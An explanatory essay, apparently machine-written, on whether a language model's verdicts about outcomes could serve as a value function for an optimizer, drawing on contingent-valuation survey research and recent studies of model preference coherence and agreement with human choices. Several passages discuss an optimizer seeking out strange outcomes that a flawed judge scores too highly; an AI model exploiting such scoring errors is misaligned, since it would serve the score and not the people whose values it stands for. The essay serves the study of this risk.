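# Using a language model's judgments of good and bad outcomes as a value function: the evidence from stated-preference research

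## The proposal and the survey research that bears on it

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a value function is a rule that gives any described outcome a number for how good it is. (Reinforcement learning uses the term differently, to mean an agent's expected future reward.) For years nobody knew how to write such a rule. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text, seem to offer a way around this problem. A researcher can describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it is good or bad, and treat the reply as the outcome's value. A second system, called the optimizer, can then search for outcomes that the first, called the judge model, scores highly.

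Economists have used a similar procedure since the 1960s. They ask members of the public what clean rivers or wild birds are worth, and governments have used the answers in lawsuits and regulation. These answers are called stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which people show by making choices with real consequences. Economists still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what the answers measure.

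### Barnett's claim

Matthew Barnett made this proposal in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), citing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, not merely what they typed. Barnett inferred that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use the replies as an adequate "human value function", where "adequate" means "about as good as humans". He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment was solved, which critics sometimes missed. He was impressed that GPT-4 gave its judgments in text that a person can read and another program can use, whereas a system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent.

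Barnett was responding to an older argument, made by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human value is too complex to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the nonprofit, illustrated this in his essay on the hidden complexity of wishes. Someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her health and many other things the wisher cared about. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A reference page from the same circle described the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and added that by 2017 every formal proposal for achieving this had been rejected immediately. Barnett thought GPT-4 showed that this part of the problem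 was easier than those writers had made it seem.

The dispute conflates three questions. The first is whether anyone can state the function in a form that another program can call. The second is whether the function remains a good guide once an optimizer searches hard for whatever it scores highly. The third is whether an AI would care about the function, which concerns the AI's motives and arises however good the function is. The survey research bears on the second question.

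Barnett's wording doesn't consistently separate specifying a utility function from optimizing it. He describes the problem as specifying a utility function "that can be optimized safely", but then sets the standard at the judgment of an average person. A function could meet that standard and still be unsafe to optimize. It might match ordinary people's judgments of nearly every outcome they encounter but be badly wrong about a few strange ones, and an optimizer would not be limited to familiar outcomes.

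### The replies

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting a value into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of value mattered because it made that step harder and more dangerous. On this view, better prediction helps about as much as smoother ball-bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly granted the point about understanding, and that his claim was about an explicit function. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, came to accept that the two were different, but did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. He asked for a concrete way in which good language models would leave humanity better placed to handle a superintelligence. Most of this exchange is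 about whether an AI would care about human values, or about who believed what in 2016, and little of it addresses how good the function is.

Soares thinks the hard part of specifying value is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares denied that ordinary people can do it, at least directly and in a form suitable for connecting to a superintelligent optimizer. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the system at whatever they would conclude after proper reflection. But if the system were pointed at a language model's representation of a human, he expected small flaws in that representation to produce large differences in the result. Barnett regards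 any standard above human-level judgment as unreasonable, and as a departure from the earlier essays, since Yudkowsky's essay on wishes referred to capturing the judgments "you would make". This is a fair reading of that essay, but it does not settle whether such judgments are good enough for a superintelligent system to optimize.

In a comment setting out his understanding of the MIRI view, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that people's answers to moral questions are not the same thing as their values, and that a powerful system that optimized hard for the answers would kill everyone. He gave no worked argument for that forecast in the comment. He imagined a computer that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole world. It would answer moral questions just as people do, but nothing inside it would correspond to the concept of human values. Matching people's answers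 is therefore little evidence that a system contains anything worth aiming at. The distinction between answers and values does not depend on the forecast, and economists had encountered it long before in their own surveys.

One participant in the exchange summarized Barnett's position as the discovery that a very short program can now point at human values by calling GPT and asking it what's good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, but that nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. The sceptic added that calling a moral philosopher would not help either.

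Defenders of the proposal gave two replies. The first was that telephoning a person fails mainly because the person is less intelligent than the system they would have to supervise. The second was that a language model built into an AI shares the system's knowledge and train of thought, whereas a stranger on the phone lacks the context, could not take it all in, and is too slow to consult on every decision. These are good replies to a complaint about access, because they show that the model would answer faster and be better informed than the stranger. But they do not show that its answer to "is this good?" measures how good the thing is. Economists have spent decades asking strangers much the same question, and their research provides evidence on whether the answers measure value.

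### Asking people what unpriced things are worth

When a tanker spills oil, some of the losses show up in markets. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, give the examples of fishermen, whose lost catch has a market price, and motel owners, who earn less than in a normal season. When a use of a place has no price, economists can often infer its value from behaviour, such as how far anglers travel to a river or how much more people pay for a house in pleasant surroundings. But a person who will never see Alaska may still care that its coast is intact. Economists call this existence value or passive-use value, and no purchase or journey reveals it. Leaving it out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing it at zero, as Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation*, while forbidding the damage outright treats its value as infinite.

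For such cases, economists devised contingent valuation, a survey method in which the answers are contingent on a scenario that the questionnaire describes. According to *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested the idea in 1947, and Robert Davis first applied it in 1963, to outdoor recreation. By 2011 a bibliography of the field had more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

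The quantity that the surveys seek has an exact definition. Write u(M, Q) for how well off a person is with income M and an amount Q of some good, say the cleanness of a river. Willingness to pay for an improvement from Q₀ to Q₁ is the sum W for which

u(M − W, Q₁) = u(M, Q₀).

It is the payment that leaves the person exactly as well off with the improvement as without it. Willingness to accept is the compensation A that would make up for going without the improvement:

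u(M + A, Q₀) = u(M, Q₁).

Both describe a trade in terms of what else a person would give up or would need to receive, so they only make sense for someone who has an income and other uses for it.

According to the OECD chapter, a questionnaire usually has three parts. The first contains questions about the respondent's attitudes to the good and experience of it. The second describes the scenario, including what would change and from what starting point, which institution would bring the change about, when, and how people would pay. It ends with the valuation question, along with reminders about substitutes and the respondent's other spending. The third covers income, age and similar characteristics, so that analysts can check the sample and see how the answers vary with circumstances.

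Researchers ask the valuation question in several ways. They may ask for the most a person would pay, offer a series of prices in which each price depends on the previous reply, or hold a mock referendum in which each respondent votes yes or no on a programme at a stated cost. In the referendum, different respondents see different costs, and analysts estimate willingness to pay from how the share of yes votes falls as the cost rises.

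Doing this well takes a lot of work. The questionnaire that Carson and his colleagues wrote after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ran to 39 pages, plus 14 of maps and photographs and 10 of cards and figures to show to respondents. Carson contrasts a proper survey with the kind many economists imagine, in which a researcher stops people in a shopping mall and asks what they would pay to save a sea otter. Designers of proper surveys use focus groups, trial interviews and pilot studies to find out whether people understand the scenario and believe it. Respondents must also think that the government may act on the results and that they would then have to pay, through a tax or a utility bill. Carson's defence of the method relies heavily on that condition, because it makes the answer something like a vote.

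### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The state funded a contingent valuation study, led by Carson, which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Jerry Hausman and two co-authors estimated the direct losses from missed recreation in Prince William Sound at about $4 million. Nearly all of the larger figure was therefore passive-use value, based on what people had told interviewers. Exxon saw the state's study and settled for roughly $3 billion, about two thirds of which it had already spent on response and restoration. The company then held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case, where the general conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable.

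Congress had meanwhile passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which gave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) the task of writing rules for assessing damage from spills. A federal appeals court had already allowed claims for passive-use losses if they could be measured reliably. NOAA asked a panel whether contingent valuation could measure them reliably. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel, and the other members were Edward Leamer, Paul Portney, Roy Radner and Howard Schuman.

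The panel, Arrow and colleagues, could not check survey estimates of passive-use value against behaviour, because no behaviour reveals that value. They concluded that "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need" before trusting that the replies correspond to anything real. They had evidence that the replies are often inconsistent. In some studies, people offered about as much to protect a small amount of a good as a large amount, a pattern known as scope insensitivity. The panel also thought people tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical.

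The panel set strict conditions. Interviewers should normally meet respondents in person, although the panel granted that telephone interviews have some advantages in cost and supervision. It thought mail surveys unlikely to give reliable estimates. The question should take the form of a referendum, with an explicit option not to answer. Respondents should hear about substitutes before they vote and be asked to explain their vote afterwards. Where designers have a choice, they should pick the option that tends to give the lower estimate. The panel also placed the burden of proof on the designers, and said it would judge a survey unreliable if, among other faults, the answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. It thought studies that followed the guidelines could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Judges and juries would hear both sides argue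 over the survey and weigh it with other evidence, and the panel did not expect a survey to fix the damages within narrow limits.

The dispute over the method continued after the panel. Twenty years later, Hausman (2012) recalled in *Contingent Valuation* that when he and Peter Diamond first reviewed the method, he was dubious and Diamond thought it hopeless, but he had since come to agree with Diamond. He described three persistent problems: overstatement when payment is hypothetical, large gaps between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and a group of related failures that includes scope insensitivity. He believed that respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until these problems are solved, Hausman would give the studies "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave the decisions to experts and the political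 process.

Carson, in the same issue of the journal, argued that research had either resolved the main objections in the method's favour or traced them to habits that people also show in real markets. Others took positions in between. *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) reviewed the evidence and offered a framework for readers to judge validity themselves. *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argued only that the debate was still open and that dismissing the method was unwarranted. Both main opponents had already been involved in the subject. Carson had led the government's study in the *Exxon Valdez* case, and Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored.

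The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Carson concedes that many surveys are inadequate. He defends an expensive kind of survey, built and tested for one particular good and given to people who think they may have to pay for it. A bare question to a language model about an arbitrary outcome is more like the shopping-mall survey about sea otters. So even if Carson is right about contingent valuation, it would take further work to show that his argument applies to the judge model.

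### From outcome to optimizer

Several steps separate an outcome from a decision based on its score. The survey and the proposal share all but the last.

| Step | Contingent valuation | A judge model as value function |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One policy change, such as fewer oil spills | Any state of affairs that a plan might bring about |
| Description | Text, maps and photographs, tested on the public | Text or images, which the optimizer itself may write |
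| Question | Usually a vote at a stated cost | A request for a verdict, a rating or a choice between two outcomes |
| Answer | Yes, no or no answer, from each of many people | Words or probabilities, from one model |
| Score | Mean or median willingness to pay | A number computed from one or more answers |
| Use | An agency or a court weighs the figure | An optimizer looks for whatever scores highest |

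Barnett's standard of "about as good as humans" applies to the judge model's answers. Somebody still has to decide what to include in the description, how to word the question and how to turn the answers into a number. A mistake in any of these steps reaches the optimizer even if the model answers exactly as a thoughtful person would.

The analogy is closest in that nobody can look up the true value of either an intact coastline or an unfamiliar future that an optimizer proposes. Researchers can compare a model's judgments with human judgments, but this measures agreement with people's stated preferences. A model that matched them perfectly would therefore reproduce any faults in those preferences, such as barely distinguishing between a small benefit and a large one, if that is how people answer when asked.

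In other respects the comparison is loose. A language model has no income and pays nothing, so the equation that defines willingness to pay does not literally apply to it. It also cannot treat a question as a vote on its own taxes, so it does not meet the condition on which Carson's defence depends. Its judgments come from training on what people have written, and people write about what they value in many settings besides surveys, including ones where they had to choose and live with the result. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model's answers share the faults of survey respondents' answers. These experiments are easier to run on a model than on people. A survey respondent who has valued the protection of one lake will remember it when asked about ten, which is one reason economists put the two questions to separate samples. A model can answer each question with no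 memory of the others, so researchers can spend an afternoon asking it about one lake, ten lakes and a thousand, in as many wordings as they like.

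## How verdicts become numbers, and whether one function fits them

Before an optimizer can use verdicts such as "good", they have to be turned into a number for each outcome, or at least a way to decide which of two outcomes scores higher. Researchers have obtained these numbers from language models by asking for a rating, by having the model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a scale to its choices, and by asking what an outcome is worth in money. The number means something different in each case. A score that ranks outcomes well can still misstate how much better one is than another, which matters when an optimizer has to trade one gain against another.

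### Ratings, choices and dollars

Rating outcomes takes one query per outcome and no statistics, but the ratings have no defined unit. If a judge model rates a new hospital 4 out of 10 and the end of malaria 8, it doesn't follow that ending malaria is worth exactly two new hospitals, or that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection to rating scales for human judges, arguing that one point out of five is not meaningfully a fifth as good as five out of five. The scale also has a maximum, so once an outcome has scored 10, an outcome a thousand times better can't score higher, and an optimizer that maximizes ratings won't favor it.

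In a forced choice, the model picks between two outcomes instead of naming a number. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models two short descriptions, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times in each order, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever description comes first. The result for each pair is a frequency, such as one outcome being chosen in 15 of 20 tries.

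To turn frequencies into a scale they used a random utility model, which treats each choice as a comparison of two noisy utilities. Their version goes back to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts. The utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μx and standard deviation σx, and the utility of y varies independently along a curve of its own. The model picks whichever is higher at the time, so that

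P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x is "global poverty rates decline by 10%", with a mean of 1.0, and y is the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, with a mean of 0.4. Both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between the means is 0.6 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85, so the ratio is about 0.71. Since Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, the language model should choose the fall in poverty about 76 times in 100. A fitting algorithm works backwards from the observed frequencies for thousands of pairs to find the means and standard deviations that come closest to reproducing them all. Much of the software that trains chatbots on human feedback uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which has the same structure but a slightly different curve.

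Asking people what they would pay for an improvement gives each judgment a unit from the start. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five human labellers, who said what they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with a better one. In one pair, the worse reply to a question about data structures was a stray spreadsheet error, and the improvement was valued at 6.34 on the study's scale. In another, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was a little more informative, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. A forced choice would have recorded one win in each case. The labellers reported that naming a sum made each judgment only 6 to 10% slower. They didn't actually pay anything, so the usual doubts about stated preferences apply.

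### What a fitted scale measures

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the poverty example by ten leaves the result at 76%, and so does adding 100 to every mean. The zero of a Thurstone scale is arbitrary, and its unit is the amount of noise in the choices. If both standard deviations were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same gap of 0.6 would produce the same choice 92% of the time. The scale therefore measures how reliably the model distinguishes between two outcomes.

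How reliably judges prefer one outcome to another is a poor measure of how much better that outcome is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a chatbot's reply, removing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Judges would choose the improved reply nearly every time in both cases, so a scale built from those frequencies would treat the improvements as equally large. Similarly, a model that can compare numbers will choose $11 over $10 about as reliably as it chooses $1 million over $10.

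Fitting many outcomes at once reduces this problem, because the fit also uses each outcome's comparisons with all the others. Many outcomes rank between $10 and $1 million, so the fit can give the two sums very different means. But $10 and $11 have nearly the same record against kayaks, elections and asteroids, so the fit gives them nearly equal means and predicts nearly even odds between them, although the model picks $11 every time. This happens because the formula assumes that the noise in one outcome is independent of the noise in the other, which is wrong for nearly identical outcomes.

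Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent set of preferences over sure outcomes determines a utility function only up to transformations that preserve the order. All of these functions pick the same top item from a list. But most plans are gambles, and the choice of function can change which gamble has the highest expected score. Suppose outcomes A, B and C score 1, 0.7 and 0. An even chance of A or C has an expected score of 0.5, so an optimizer that maximizes expected score chooses B. Squaring every score preserves the ranking of the three outcomes but lowers B to 0.49, so the optimizer chooses the gamble instead.

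Choices over lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities) can settle which function to use. If the model is indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C, then B scores 0.7, not 0.49, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The theory comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists its four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third (transitivity). Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them (continuity). A component that two lotteries share makes no difference to the choice between them (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*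 (2026) notes that any two such functions for the same agent differ only in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. It is therefore meaningful to say that A improves on B by three sevenths as much as B improves on C, because this describes which gambles the agent would accept.

In a related result, Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training algorithm given only which of two replies is better can select the best available model under every possible set of true preferences. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100, while its rival makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two others. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, and the comparison data don't show that its one loss outweighs those wins.

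### The evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's choices reflect one underlying order or are just separate reactions. They wrote 500 widely varied outcomes. In some, "you" receive a kayak, become a fry cook at McDonald's or spend three hours on an infographic. In others, an asteroid devastates the Earth or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs. These outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so a program chose which pairs to use, focusing on those that looked closely matched and had rarely come up. The team did this for 23 models, 18 with open weights and five proprietary.

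Larger models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. As model size increased, the fitted Thurstone utilities also became steadily better at predicting which of two outcomes a model would choose. The team concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

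The biggest models in that study date from 2024, but the ranking result also holds in newer ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fit on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with separate scales for religions, animal species, countries and policies. On pairs left out of the fit, the utilities predicted the model's choice 94% of the time on average, and never less than 88.9%.

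Mazeika and colleagues treated each lottery as one more outcome, fitted a utility to it, and compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the odds implicit, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, which is in effect a lottery over possible candidates. For both kinds, the gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller in larger models. Of all their results, this one bears most directly on whether differences between scores mean anything, because the Thurstone formula does not guarantee that a lottery's utility will equal the average of its prizes' utilities. But the trend does not show that the gap is small enough, even in the larger models, for an optimizer to rely on the scores.

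It is also unclear how much a good fit proves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that the method treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation. Yet researchers use its results to support claims about trade-offs, such as how many units of B a model would give up for one of A. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise the philosophers' objection that one can nearly always fit some utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think the better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases.

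The researchers took outcomes from the set of 500 and had a language model write three worse and three better variants of each, which together with the original made a ladder of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders after people and a second model had checked them. Then they compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to an unrelated one, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. Its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome should therefore never fall as that outcome improves.

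Models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97% of the time when shown them side by side. When the steps were compared with the unrelated outcomes instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose without a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share, at 80%, while GPT-5.4 had 41% without reasoning and 59% with it. Larger models were not clearly better, as GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The share was lowest for personal freedom and religion, and highest for the subject the study calls life and species.

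This test is strict because a single small dip anywhere in seven points counts as failure. Most of the failing curves still rose overall, and the closest dip-free curve accounted for about 93% of the variation on average. But each dip is a contradiction of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues rarely found: the model prefers the improved outcome to the original, the original to the unrelated outcome, and the unrelated outcome to the improved one. The two findings are probably compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes usually differ widely in value, so a rough ranking is enough to order them consistently. The ladders test the fine distinctions that an optimizer depends on when it improves a plan in small steps.

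### Two ways of asking for the same dollar value

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested magnitudes directly in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They studied an increasingly common commercial use, in which a software agent reads a customer's description of what they want, asks a language model to put numbers on it, and chooses on the customer's behalf. They asked the models two kinds of question. In an item question, the model estimates the most the customer would pay for, say, a particular flight. In an exchange question, the model is shown two flights with listed prices and estimates how much the price of one would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them.

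If the customer's values form a single utility function in dollars, the model's answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose its answers are that the customer would pay up to $500 for flight X and $450 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $400 and $300. Buying X would leave the customer $100 better off and buying Y $150 better off, so the answer to the exchange question should be that Y could cost $50 more. In symbols, an offer a of item x at price p has utility U(a) = U(x) − p, and the exchange answer for offers a and b should equal U(b) − U(a). The researchers assumed nothing else about U, so each item could have any value.

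The first local test, P1, compares the direct exchange answer for a and b with the sum of the answers along a route through other offers. For a route through one offer m, the sum is [U(m) − U(a)] + [U(b) − U(m)]. U(m) cancels, so the route should make no difference. The second local test, P2, compares the exchange answer with the figure implied by two item questions, as in the flight example. A global test finds the item values that best fit all the answers at once and measures the remaining error.

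Ford and colleagues wrote listings for 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, with each room at three prices, and three customer descriptions for each domain. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times per question, and compared the average answers so that variation between calls would largely cancel out. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of typical listed prices and the share of comparisons that failed each local test. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the item questions and the exchange question clearly favoured opposite offers.

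| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Failed P1 | Failed P2 | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
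| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ran the global test nine times for each model, once per customer description. Five of the six models failed all nine times. Qwen failed four times, and also has the lowest failure rates in P1 and P2 despite the largest error on hotels, which suggests that its answers varied so much that the tests had trouble detecting a fixed inconsistency. The error for hotels ran from $104 to $247. The hotel questions had a different structure from the rest, so the gap between domains may have little to do with hotels themselves. The errors for flights and apartments are modest, and an agent that booked flights using these numbers would often do no harm, but even in these two domains no set of values reproduces the answers.

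The equation U(a) = U(x) − p assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at any level of spending. A traveller with only $300 might name $300 as the most they would pay for a good flight and also for a better one, yet still clearly prefer the better one. This traveller would fail P2 without being confused. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out binding budgets and wealth effects. They also used no human subjects, so they can't say whether people would do better, or which of the two questions comes closer to what a customer wants.

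### How a tidy ranking can have untidy magnitudes

The results on rankings and the results on dollars don't conflict, because they concern different properties of the answers. Coherent dollar amounts guarantee a coherent ranking, but not the reverse. Suppose a judge model compares three hotel rooms at the same price. It rates room B as worth $10 more than room A, C as worth $10 more than B, and C as worth $50 more than A. It ranks C above B and B above A in every comparison, so the ranking has no cycles. But no three dollar values fit all three answers, because the first two imply that C is worth $20 more than A, not $50. The closest values are $0, $20 and $40 for A, B and C, which miss each answer by $10.

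Most of the evidence for coherence concerns how models rank outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues computed accuracy, they reduced each prediction to which of the two outcomes came out ahead, so a fit could predict 94% of choices correctly and still get the sizes of the gaps between outcomes badly wrong. Only their lottery results test those sizes. They also asked about states of the world, while the other team asked about things for sale, and a model could be coherent about one and not the other. No one has yet run the dollar tests on outcomes like the end of malaria, which have no market price to guide the model.

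How much this matters depends on what the optimizer does with the score. If it only has to pick the best of a dozen finished plans, a sound ranking is enough. If it has to decide whether a likely small benefit justifies an unlikely disaster, or how to divide a budget between clean water and schools, the sizes of the differences between scores also matter. In those cases, two reasonable ways of asking the judge model can lead to different decisions. In the dollar study, different ways of asking sometimes led to different decisions even in a simple choice between two offers.

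### How near the verdicts are to human ones

A judge model's verdicts could be coherent and still reflect values that no person shares. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices between lives with people's. They wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long and running from birth to death, and randomly varied details including the person's income, age at death, whether work had been hard, and whether health had been good. A sample of 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of these stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves, making 29,748 choices in all. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer as an adult American. The human results were unpublished when the model gave its answers, so they can't have been in its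 training data.

Two people who read the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered at once and about 68% when it reasoned first (correlations of 0.33 and 0.36). The model's answer is therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another person's answer is.

Part of the explanation is that people answer inconsistently. Respondents who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. If a person answers at random a share ν of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference, the correlation between the two answers should be (1 − ν)², which puts ν at 1 − √0.49, or 30%. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives 6 to 9%. People also have different preferences. After correcting for random answers, an average of 20% of people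 prefer the life that the majority rejects. Even a model that always identified the majority's preference would reach a correlation of only about 0.38 with a random person's choice, and GPT-5.4 came close to that. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and in 92% with reasoning. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be 100% or much lower.

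The results for trade-offs were more mixed. The team used the choices to estimate how much income each feature of a life was worth. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, its valuations of whole stories, with their marriages, careers and hobbies, closely matched people's, but its valuations of single features matched less well. Relative to income, it valued a longer life 44% more than people did and freedom from hardship at work 32% less, though the estimates are so uncertain that these differences could be due to chance. With reasoning, it valued longevity 126% more than people did and avoiding hardship 75% more, and chance does not easily explain the longevity figure. Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at matching the rates at which they trade one thing for another. Across the study's eight model set-ups, the value placed on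 longevity ranged from 72% below the human figure to 126% above it.

Evidence on many more models comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. For each one he measured how far nine factors, such as age, social status and the number of people at risk, shifted its choices. He then computed the distance D between these nine numbers and the human averages. It fell with model size S roughly as

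D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger was thus about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned before answering were closer still, especially small ones. The sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates. The human sample leans towards Western countries, and Takemoto notes that nobody has checked what a given reduction in distance means in practice. A model could match all nine averages and still decide many individual crashes differently from most people, because the averages don't show how the factors combine in a particular case.

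### What agreement with people would establish

Close agreement would show that a judge model can stand in for a survey of ordinary people on questions like the ones tested. This supports Barnett's claim for familiar outcomes. It also partly answers the sceptic who compared the proposal to dialling a random phone number, because GPT-5.4 predicts people's choices on the life stories better than a randomly chosen person would.

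Matching the average answer would not show that the answer is correct. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether the model has recovered what people value or has copied systematic biases that look like values. They suggest testing models on problems where the right answer is known and people often miss it. The Moral Machine doesn't provide this check, because a model gets closer to the target by giving a character's gender, physical fitness and social status the same weight participants did, whether or not those traits should count at all.

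An average also doesn't reflect everyone's preferences. A score that tracked the majority perfectly would still go against one person in five on a typical pair of lives, and an optimizer that acted on it would always choose what the majority preferred. That study also asked respondents which life they would want for themselves, which is a narrower question than whether an outcome is good because it leaves out how a life affects other people.

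Finally, the judge model's agreement with people has been shown only for the kinds of cases people have judged. The characters in the life stories die between the ages of 60 and 90, with incomes within a third of what is typical for their occupation. The survey includes no human judgments of a 900-year life, so we can't use it to measure how far the model's score for one would be from people's.

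## Why people's valuations respond weakly to amount

In many surveys, what people say they would pay for a good hardly depends on how much of it they would get. Economists and psychologists have argued about the reason since the 1980s. Some of their explanations describe mistakes and others describe reasonable preferences, so which explanation is right affects whether a judge model should copy the pattern.

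### The bird study

The best-known example comes from research that Exxon funded after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia about waterfowl that die each year in open ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States. A hypothetical federal rule would require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, and households would pay for this through higher prices. Each shopper received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random, in which the nets would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths, and was asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year.

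After the researchers removed answers they considered invalid, the average payments were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. William Desvousges, who led the work, later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In a companion survey on oil spills, shoppers offered an average of $144 a year for response centres that would limit damage from spills under 50,000 gallons, but only $95 for a programme that included those centres and would also limit damage from larger spills.

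The averages are imprecise because individual answers to the bird question varied widely. The averages for the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups differ by $8, give or take about $29 based on the published standard deviations. The true average could therefore have been nearly 50% higher for a hundred times as many birds, but not close to a hundred times as high.

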